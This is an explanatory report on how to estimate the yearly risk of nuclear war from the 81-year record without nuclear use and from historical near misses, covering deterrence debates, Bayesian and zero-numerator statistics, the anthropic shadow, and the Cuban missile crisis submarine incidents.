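# Estimating the Risk of Nuclear War from Years Without Use and from Near Misses

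## The record since 1945 and two ways to read it

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later it dropped another on Nagasaki. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*, puts the dead at 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A war in which both sides use nuclear weapons has never happened, which makes its likelihood hard to estimate.

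As of December 2026, the clean record, meaning the period without nuclear use in war, was 81 years long, though its latest years were not calm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear History* (2026), a notice for an event that August, calls the bombings of 1945 the last use of nuclear weapons in war. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to a United Nations conference that ended on 4 December, describes threats to use nuclear weapons, threats to resume testing, and attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities over the previous five years, but mentions no use. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

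The same 81 years include many near misses, incidents that went through some of the steps leading to catastrophe but stopped before the last. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces a list of thirteen between 1962 and 2002 from the London institute Chatham House. The best known are the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the false alarm of September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be wrong. Another began with a faulty computer chip. Eight decades without nuclear use look like evidence that the risk is low, but it is difficult to decide how much the thirteen close calls count against that.

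### What deterrence is

People who think the risk is low base their case on both the record and a theory of why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguishes two ways of keeping an enemy from attacking. A state can defend itself so well that an attack would fail, or it can deter the enemy by threatening a punishment so severe that an attack would not be worth making even if it succeeded. A purely deterrent force provides no defense, but it must be able to hit back after absorbing the first blow, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that deterrence means the aggressor must be certain that attacking would be suicide.

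Waltz then argues that states are careless when they expect to lose little in a war, as Britain and France were when they blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s, and careful when they expect a war to be ruinous. Nuclear weapons make the possible loss so large that even a small chance of retaliation should stop a government. Waltz made this argument after 35 quiet years, but it does not depend on that number. Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* quotes a passage in which Waltz and Robert Art put the probability of war between the superpowers at "practically nil", citing military deployments and the fear of escalation.

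The argument is strongest for wars that somebody decides to start. It is weaker for an accidental or unauthorized launch, or for retaliation against an attack mistakenly believed to be under way. McNamara made this point while in office, in his "No Cities" speech of 1962. He said that a surprise nuclear attack would not be a rational act for any enemy, but that this was no guarantee against nuclear war, since nations sometimes act in ways that are hard to explain rationally.

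### Two disagreements

James Schlesinger, secretary of defense under Nixon and Ford, said in a 2009 interview that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity" (RealClearWorld, *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World*, 2009). Robert McNamara, an earlier defense secretary, held nearly the opposite view in old age. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*, he credited luck for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". He was worried partly about how little time leaders would have to decide. According to his *Apocalypse Soon* (2005), when he was in office the commander of the US strategic forces had two to three minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was valid, then about ten more to reach the president, let him confer, and pass on the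 decision.

Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, presents these two men's views as the two possible answers to one question. Hellman is a Stanford engineer, best known for his work in cryptography, who has argued since 2008 for a numerical estimate of the risk and puts it near one percent a year. The pairing is useful but a little unfair to Schlesinger, who was talking about whether nuclear weapons are needed. In his keynote at the 2010 Strategic Deterrence Symposium, Schlesinger argued that the fewer weapons there are, the more a state gains by cheating and hiding some, and that disarmed states would race to rearm at a rumor that another had begun. Someone could accept both arguments and still believe, without contradiction, that the yearly risk is one percent.

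Still, relying on anything in perpetuity is comfortable only if its yearly chance of failure is tiny, and this is what Hellman takes Schlesinger to imply. McNamara's sentence would be true even if the risk were one in a million a year, because any constant risk above zero will eventually destroy nations over an indefinite time, but the danger would then hardly be urgent. In practice, the two positions differ on how large the yearly risk is.

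The second disagreement is between Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. Waltz found it odd that so many people inferred an unhappy nuclear future from a happy nuclear past. By 2010, in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he was claiming that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another, and that only this proposition "has passed every test" against history. That claim is too strong. Hellman counts the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, in Kashmir, as a war, and the Chatham House list includes it as a near miss. Both countries had tested warheads the year before.

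Sagan starts from organizations instead of states. Governments may intend to act rationally, but large organizations carry out their decisions, and those organizations follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option and protect their own interests. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book he and Waltz later wrote as a debate under the same title as Waltz's paper, Sagan lists three operational requirements for stable deterrence. States must not attack a rival preventively while it is still building its arsenal, both sides' forces must be able to survive a first strike, and the arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Sagan thinks military organizations left to themselves will tend to fail on all three. He compares the superpowers' passage through the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, where one safe crossing doesn't prove that the ice will hold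 the next time.

Sagan's earlier book on American nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concludes that the armed forces controlled their weapons less successfully than the public knew, but more successfully than anyone should reasonably have expected. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) reproduces the passage. Sagan also argued for shifting the burden of proof to those who expect safe management forever, who should have to justify that expectation without pointing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

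Borrie supports this with a parable that Nassim Taleb adapted from Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey grows more confident with every feeding until it is killed the day before Thanksgiving. The parable shows that a clean record is compatible with imminent disaster, but not that disaster is likely. Many things that have lasted a long time go on to last a good while longer.

The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) jokes, with a basis in arithmetic, that the debate is an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time.

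### How a yearly risk adds up

The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once in a given year. If that chance is $p$ every year, the chance of getting through $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one occurrence is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the risk of nuclear war is one percent a year, the chance of avoiding it for 85 years, about the life expectancy of a child born today, is $0.99^{85}$, or roughly 43 percent. That leaves a 57 percent chance of war. By Hellman's figures, an annual risk of a third of a percent gives 25 percent over the same lifetime, and three percent gives 92 percent. At one in a hundred million a year, which he gives as comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid, the lifetime risk stays below one in a million. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten can therefore still be useful.

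The formula pools past years under the constant-rate assumption, which treats the risk as the same every year, but nobody believes this literally. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it made up 0.13 percent of the time. He keeps the assumption because no one can predict when the next such month will come.

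Assuming a constant annual risk makes little difference to the estimated chance of getting through the past years, but it can greatly overstate future risk if the danger has fallen. Suppose 42 years carried a risk of 1.9 percent each and another 42 carried 0.1 percent each. The average is one percent, and the chance of getting through all 84 years is almost the same as under a constant one percent. But if the dangerous years came first and the lower rate continues, the total risk over the next 42 years is 4 percent, compared with 34 percent under the constant rate. An online essay, *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, argues for a decline roughly like this, at least for accidents. A reply to it objects that states other than the United States release far fewer documents, so many close calls may be missing from the count.

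A Poisson process is the continuous version of the same idea. It assumes that events occur independently at a fixed average rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the chance of no event in $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If alarms occur on average once in twenty years, the chance of none in forty years is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent. If the rate of war is one percent a year, the chance of at least one war in 85 years is again 57 percent. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one crisis can lead to another or make governments more cautious.

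### Which event, counted from when

Published estimates of "the risk of nuclear war" often refer to different things. At least three events need to be kept apart.

- Any nuclear use means any hostile nuclear explosion, including one between India and Pakistan or one by terrorists.
- A US-Russian exchange is the war that most people have in mind, with hundreds or thousands of warheads.
- An inadvertent nuclear war is one begun by a state that wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack.

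An inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is one kind of US-Russian nuclear exchange, and such an exchange is one kind of nuclear use. Each broader category is at least as likely as the narrower one, so an estimate for inadvertent war is only a lower bound on the risk of an exchange or of any nuclear use.

*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) collects figures based on widely differing definitions. One of the highest is the physicist Richard Garwin's 20 percent a year, or about 90 percent in a decade, but it concerns nuclear terrorism against an American or European city. Hellman's 2008 estimate was for a Cuban-type crisis that ends in nuclear use. The model that Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published in 2013 covers only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Hellman's later chapter uses "nuclear war", "full-scale nuclear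 war" and "failure of nuclear deterrence" interchangeably, while granting that a nuclear war could stay limited, so his one percent has to be compared with other figures carefully. Waltz's claim covers war of any kind between nuclear-armed states.

The starting date also matters. A count of all nuclear use from 1 August 1945 includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Starting a few weeks later excludes them, but the first four years still provide little evidence about mutual deterrence, because only the United States had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949. Hellman starts in 1955, by which time he considers both arsenals large enough. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a book on the arms race, dates a basic Soviet arsenal to around 1960.

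| Count begins | Years to 2026 | Chance of a clean record at 1% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, after Nagasaki | 81 | 44% | 8% |
| 1949 | 77 | 46% | 10% |
| 1955 | 71 | 49% | 12% |
| 1960 | 66 | 52% | 13% |

Moving the start by fifteen years changes these percentages only slightly, but it has a larger effect on what the record measures. A count from 1945 is suited to estimating whether anyone will use nuclear weapons, while a count from 1955 or 1960 is suited to estimating whether two states that can destroy each other will refrain from using them.

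### The coin that wobbles

How much a clean record changes a person's view depends on what the person believed at the start. Suppose a coin is either fair or has tails on both sides, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. These starting probabilities are called the prior. After three tails in a row, the probability that the coin is fair falls from one half to one ninth, which is called the posterior. Someone who began 99 percent sure that the coin was fair would still be about 93 percent sure after the same three tosses. Waltz and Sagan are in a similar position. Waltz's theory of costs gives him a prior heavily in favor of safety, Sagan's theory of organizations gives him one heavily against it, and years without nuclear use by themselves bring their views together only slowly.

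Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss, with heads for a nuclear war and tails for none. Writing in 2021, he counted 66 tails in a row, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads. But the way the coin lands also provides evidence. If every toss had dropped flat at once, that would suggest a coin heavily weighted toward tails. If some tosses teetered on the edge before falling, heads is more likely than the results alone suggest. Hellman writes that the coin clearly teetered in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

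Estimating the risk of nuclear war from near misses requires an escalation probability, the chance that a crisis or alarm ends in nuclear use. If grave crises come once in fifty years and half of them end in nuclear use, the annual probability is about one percent. Alarms that come every year and end in nuclear use one time in a hundred give the same figure. Researchers can estimate the frequency of crises and alarms roughly from the historical record, but because none has yet ended in nuclear use, they have to base the escalation probability on judgment about how near each one came.

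The two readings disagree most sharply about that judgment, and both draw on the Cuban missile crisis. Waltz cites Kennedy and Khrushchev's behavior in the crisis as proof that nuclear weapons make leaders exceedingly cautious. McNamara, who took part in Kennedy's deliberations, thought both men were rational but said that luck had saved them.

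## What years without nuclear use can show by themselves

Counting years requires no judgment about how near any crisis came to war. Each of the 81 years since Nagasaki counts as one trial, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in any of them. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the observed frequency is zero divided by the number of trials. Doctors often face the same problem, for instance when a surgeon has never lost a patient or a new drug has not yet harmed anyone. The risk in such cases is probably low but not necessarily zero, and there are several ways to estimate it.

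### Upper limits and best estimates

A common first step is to look for the highest risk that still fits the record tolerably well. Setting the chance of $n$ clean years, $(1-p)^n$, at 5 percent and solving for the annual probability $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which for 81 years is 3.6 percent. If the true risk were higher, a record this clean would come up less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly three, so $3/n$ is a good approximation (3.7 percent here). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons with more than 30 patients. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler use a limit of this kind as a check on their model of false alarms.

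The upper limit is a worst case, and it makes a poor estimate of the actual risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent, but the real risk is likely to be much closer to zero. Someone who took 3.6 percent a year as the best estimate for nuclear war would have to put the chance of one in the next 81 years at 95 percent, because the limit is the annual risk at which 81 years without one would have only a 5 percent chance. For a single best estimate, Quigley and colleagues propose $2/(5n)$, which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For 81 years, it gives 0.5 percent a year.

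The older approach is Bayesian. It begins with a prior spread over every possible value of $p$ and lets the clean years reshape it. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After $n$ clean years the posterior density is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, and its mean is

$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

For 81 years this is 1/83, or 1.2 percent. Counting 1945 as one year of nuclear use among 82 would double the estimate to 2.4 percent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its estimate is $0.5/(n+1)$, about 0.6 percent.

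Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior are both meant to be neutral, yet their estimates differ by a factor of about two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) helps explain why. Both priors are beta distributions, and a Beta($a,b$) prior is equivalent to having already seen $a$ events in $a+b$ trials. After $n$ more trials without an event, the estimate becomes $a/(a+b+n)$. Laplace's prior therefore amounts to one imaginary war in two imaginary years, and the Jeffreys prior to half a war in one year. Since the real record contains no nuclear wars, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. More years without one lower both estimates but don't close the proportional gap, so even after 810 years Laplace's estimate would be about twice the other.

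| Prior | Equivalent evidence | Estimate after 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1 war in 2 years | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 war in 1 year | 0.6% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 war in 100 years | 0.55% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.1 war in 10 years | 0.11% |

The last two rows describe people who both expected a yearly risk of one percent before looking at the record. The first was fairly confident that the risk was around that size. The second thought it was most likely negligible, with a small chance of being large. Eighty-one years without nuclear use make the large values implausible, so the second person's estimate falls about five times as far as the first's.

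Winkler and colleagues object to the so-called neutral priors because they put half their weight on values above 0.5, which nobody believes in most such problems. The objection is fairly strong for nuclear war. A uniform prior gives a 90 percent probability to risks above 10 percent a year and only 0.1 percent to risks below 0.1 percent a year, so it comes close to ruling out Waltz's view before considering any evidence. After 81 years without nuclear use, the probability that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent has risen to 8 percent under the uniform prior, and it is 31 percent under the Jeffreys prior.

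As a remedy, they recommend a prior that reflects what people actually know. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. A prior centered on the old agent's risk gives an estimate of 0.022 percent. Nuclear deterrence has no similar predecessor with a known risk, so an informed prior would have to come from the history of earlier wars or from a theory of how states and military organizations behave, and people disagree about those too.

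They also advise keeping the whole posterior distribution instead of a single summary, which matters for long forecasts. Compounding Laplace's 1.2 percent over the next 81 years gives a 62 percent chance of nuclear use. The full posterior gives about 50 percent, because it includes the possibility that the risk is much lower than its average, which would make another 81 years without use likely. With the Jeffreys prior, the full posterior gives about 29 percent.

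### Comparing the rival risks

Checking how well each disputed risk fits the record may be more useful than averaging. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use is about 92 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, 44 percent if it is 1 percent, 8 percent if it is 3 percent, and 0.02 percent if it is 10 percent.

A steady risk of 10 percent a year is therefore very unlikely, since it would produce a record like the real one only about once in 5,000 tries. Three percent also seems to fit the record poorly. But the record is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 percent as it is if the risk is 1 percent. Suppose someone begins 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. After 81 years without nuclear use, that person should be 95 percent sure of the lower risk. Someone who begins with the opposite odds should go from 10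 percent to 19 percent sure of the lower risk, and so should still think the higher one much more likely.

The clean record favors even an annual risk of exactly zero, which would make such a record certain, over a 1 percent risk by only 2.3 to one. Steward's Air War College paper, *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, similarly concludes that the available data and arguments cannot distinguish a nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000. The clean record would have to last about 330 years, until roughly 2276, to favor a 0.1 percent annual risk over 1 percent by twenty to one.

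So someone who believes the yearly risk is 0.1 percent or less must base most of that confidence on something other than the count of years. The obvious source is the theory of deterrence, and Steward reviews attempts to test it with statistics on all wars. States with nuclear weapons took part in almost 20 percent of the world's wars after 1946, though on average they made up less than 4 percent of its states. Yet apart from the Kargil War, they never fought each other. Once a state had acquired nuclear weapons, its military disputes escalated to war only a third as often as before. Both facts are consistent with deterrence, but rich countries with closely linked economies have other reasons to avoid fighting each other.

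Two more formal studies that Steward compares show how thin the data are. Robert Rauchhaus analyzed pairs of states and found that non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Standard regressions can produce such enormous ratios when they are used to estimate the frequency of an event that never occurs in the data. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used a method that handles this problem. Without Kargil, they found that non-nuclear pairs were 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear pairs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 30. With Kargil, non-nuclear pairs were about half as likely to fight, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. Whether nuclear weapons seem to prevent or encourage war therefore depends on whether one small conflict is counted, and by Steward's account that conflict was only about 100 battle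 deaths away from being classified differently.

### When the risk is not constant

All these calculations assume a constant rate. If the risk varied, 3.6 percent is still roughly an upper limit on its average, but it does not show how the risk was spread over the years.

The risk could have been spread very unevenly over the years. If the Cuban missile crisis had carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear war and every other year had carried none, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period would have been 50 percent, slightly higher than under a steady risk of one percent a year. The eighty quiet years therefore provide almost no evidence about how dangerous the year of the crisis was.

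If most of the risk comes from crises, the number of crises measures exposure better than the number of years, and it is far smaller. Steward counts three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Israel reportedly armed eight aircraft with nuclear weapons, and Kargil in 1999. If each had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, there was still a 73 percent chance that none would. With three trials, the exact 95 percent upper limit on the chance of nuclear war per crisis is 63 percent, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 20 percent. Three crises without nuclear war restrict the escalation probability so little that any useful estimate has to come from the details of the crises.

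The rate may also have fallen over time, because governments have installed hotlines and safer warheads and have had decades of practice. But a record of no nuclear use is equally probable whether the dangerous years came first or last, so evidence that the rate fell has to come from the systems and procedures themselves. If the 42 dangerous years in the earlier example had come after the 42 safer ones, the risk over the next 42 years would be 55 percent instead of 4 percent.

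Someone who thinks the Cold War was too different from the present to help estimate today's risk can start counting at its end, but this leaves a shorter record. For the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the upper limit is 8.2 percent a year and Laplace's rule gives 2.7 percent. The present may well be safer than 1962, but the years since 1991 are too few to show it.

New nuclear states raise the same difficulty. Steward names North Korea and possibly Iran as sources of further uncertainty. India and Pakistan have faced each other as declared nuclear powers only since 1998, so the limit for that pair alone is about 10 percent a year. Applying Laplace's rule to every pair of rivals and combining the results would be a mistake, because the rule adds one imaginary war for each pair, and nine states make 36 pairs. Even if every pair had gone 81 years without nuclear use, the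 combined risk would come to about 35 percent a year, which the world's record as a whole rules out.

### Whether the peace since 1945 is unusual

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but large wars have happened often enough to count. If nuclear weapons or anything else made the world after 1945 much more peaceful, large wars might have become less frequent. Clauset (2019) tests this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003.

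Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of wars. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Historians often call this later period the long peace.

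To find out whether five is surprisingly few, Clauset simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. Each simulation kept the actual starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 percent of these histories, at least 64 years passed with five or fewer large wars. About 11 percent had a burst as violent as 1914–1939. By this test the long peace is an ordinary fluctuation. War sizes vary so much, from the minimum of 1,000 battle deaths to more than 16 million in the Second World War, that we should expect long runs of small wars.

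The test isn't powerful. Large wars were half as frequent after 1939 as before, and Clauset estimates that this pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically significant. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, reaching significance would take only a few decades less. He accepts that the causes of war may have changed and argues only that a dramatic change in the worldwide pattern is unlikely. Europe may have become more peaceful while other regions became less so.

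Whether wars have become smaller also depends on how their size is measured. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and looked for a year after which the proportion of larger wars fell. Using raw battle deaths, he put the probability of a decline no higher than 0.37 for any year after the Second World War. Dividing deaths by world population raised the probability above 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, with 1947 as the most likely turning point. Clauset objects to this adjustment because it assumes that a larger population anywhere makes wars everywhere more deadly. Deaths per head are a sensible measure of one person's danger, but raw deaths seem more relevant to whether a great war will happen at all.

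For nuclear war, the study's main implication is that the long peace isn't statistical proof that deterrence works, because a world without any new cause of peace would often look the same. The study doesn't show that deterrence fails, either. Deterrence theory is about states that can destroy each other, and none of the five large wars after 1940 had nuclear-armed states on both sides. A real effect confined to a few pairs of states could easily be too small to detect in a worldwide count of wars.

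Clauset's model also gives a 43 percent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years, or about one such war every 161 years. That rate, about 0.6 percent a year, might serve as the missing informed prior for nuclear war. But using it that way assumes that nuclear weapons have not made great wars rarer and that a great war would involve nuclear weapons. People who disagree about the risk of nuclear war also disagree about the first assumption.

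### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The calculations so far treat the record of no nuclear use as ordinary evidence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that such a record can mislead because of an observation selection effect, in which only survivors can look back at it. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody survives to observe.

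Their example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and the inhabitants would survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 with someone to study the past. On 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, the inhabitants would find an eruption. An estimate based on what these survivors find would put the risk at about 9 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

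In general, if $P$ is the chance of the catastrophe and $Q$ the chance of surviving it, the understatement is a factor of

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

The factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. If nobody can survive an event, no survivor will find one in the past, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates of its probability based on history deserve no confidence. They list nuclear war among the man-made threats to humanity but concentrate on natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had argued similarly that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

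Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The example assumes that all thousand planets have the same known risk. People trying to estimate an unknown risk also have to consider how likely they were to survive under each possible value. A long survival is strong evidence that catastrophes are rare, and Thomas argues that this evidence exactly makes up for the catastrophes missing from the record.

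A longer history shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet know that each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and they find two eruptions in the past 22 generations, a frequency of one in eleven. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per generation is one half or one in eleven. Surviving for 22 generations is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Among survivors, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is one half. The second comparison reflects a real selection effect, but the first outweighs it. Together they favor one in eleven by about 5,000 to one, in line with the observed frequency. Thomas says that relying on the second comparison alone is like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

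Thomas argues, against defenders of the anthropic shadow, that survival can count as evidence even though survivors could not have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, Jill lives on Mars, safe from any eruption on Earth, and studies the history of Earth, where Jack lives. She could have found everyone on Earth dead, so when she finds them alive, it seems obvious that she may treat this as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows all the same facts about Earth's history. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining observers whose sky has a color that depends on past catastrophes but adds nothing to what they can already learn from the historical record.

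Thomas's case seems stronger, though it relies on a contested assumption. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on the outcome. Thomas holds that people should match their confidence to the known chances, as they would with a coin, and set aside puzzles about who they might have been. The dispute changes little in some applications. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the supposed bias by using Earth's late formation. If planet-destroying events were common, surviving observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early. They concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

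The dispute matters even less for nuclear war, because the effect depends on nobody being left to look back. Let $Q$ be the chance that observers survive each nuclear war. If Thomas is wrong and only histories with surviving observers should count, the chance of a clean record in such a history is $\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p+pQ}\right)^{81}$. When $Q$ is close to one, the denominator is close to one too, so the result is close to $(1-p)^{81}$, the chance when all histories count.

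| Annual risk | Observers always survive | 90% chance of survival | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 48% | 66% | 92% |
| 3% | 8% | 11% | 29% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 1.3% | 41% |

If the chance of survival is 90 percent, the correction hardly changes anything, and even at 50 percent, a risk of ten percent a year is still very hard to reconcile with the record. The 81 years lose most of their value as evidence only if nuclear war would nearly always leave no observers. That is implausible for a war between India and Pakistan or for the use of a single weapon, because most of the world would survive either. A full exchange between the United States and Russia would be far worse, but it would have to kill almost everyone, including people in countries that no warhead hit, to leave no observers. The bombings of Hiroshima and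 Nagasaki left many survivors, whose accounts are part of the record.

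## How close the recorded near misses came

Counting years without nuclear use gives 1962 and 1983 the same weight as any other year. Judging how dangerous they were requires examining the incidents to see how many steps toward nuclear use had already happened, what stopped the rest, and who says so. The source often matters most, because some of the best-known evidence is one person's memory, written down decades later, and newly opened archives have made some famous incidents look worse and others much milder.

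### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed six days later to remove the missiles. Several of the most dangerous moments came on Saturday 27 October.

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans hunting them did not know this and dropped small explosive charges to signal them to surface. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard the B-59. In a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described temperatures of 50 °C in the compartments, fainting sailors and unreliable contact with Moscow. When the B-59 surfaced with flat batteries, American planes passed 20 to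 30 meters above its tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past it.

According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought a war had started. He ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called the captain back and calmed him. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

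This version rests largely on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Officers from the B-59 confirmed that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but in his talk he mentions neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own role. He says only that a captain in that position might have dived on instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane was firing at the submarine or past it.

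Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit on board, gave a different account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), in which the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. Savitsky shouted "We're going to blast them now!", then brought his anger under control, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes a consultation, whereas in popular retellings Arkhipov vetoes a launch.

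*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites a 2007 work by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya for the view that Arkhipov helped calm the captain but that the submarine was never close to launching. Her *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005), however, concludes that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. She also conducted the interview with Ketov, and the Archive itself says that the captain "came close".

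American deck logs confirm the chase and the surfacing, but they cannot show what Savitsky said. Even if Ketov was right, the crew would still have had to receive the order, prepare the torpedo, aim it and fire, and Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the loss of a ship. Nuclear war therefore required more steps than the phrase "one man saved the world" implies. It is still alarming that a blocked stairway and a calm colleague kept the order from going further, since nobody had planned either as a safeguard.

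The Soviet troops in Cuba had close to a hundred tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) stresses that the American officials who wanted to invade didn't know this. They learned it only in 1992. The danger depended on an invasion, which Kennedy never ordered. Moscow had also forbidden its commander in Cuba to use the warheads without permission, and repeated the ban on 27 October.

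It is uncertain how far that ban would have held under attack, because on the same day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow, killing the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored bombing an antiaircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. Another U-2 got lost on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home, but the fighters never met. Records from both sides provide good evidence for both flights, but any war that might have followed is conjecture.

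The estimates Hellman collects by American participants in the Cuban missile crisis differ widely. Kennedy, as quoted by his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen in 1965, put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McNamara feared he might never see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

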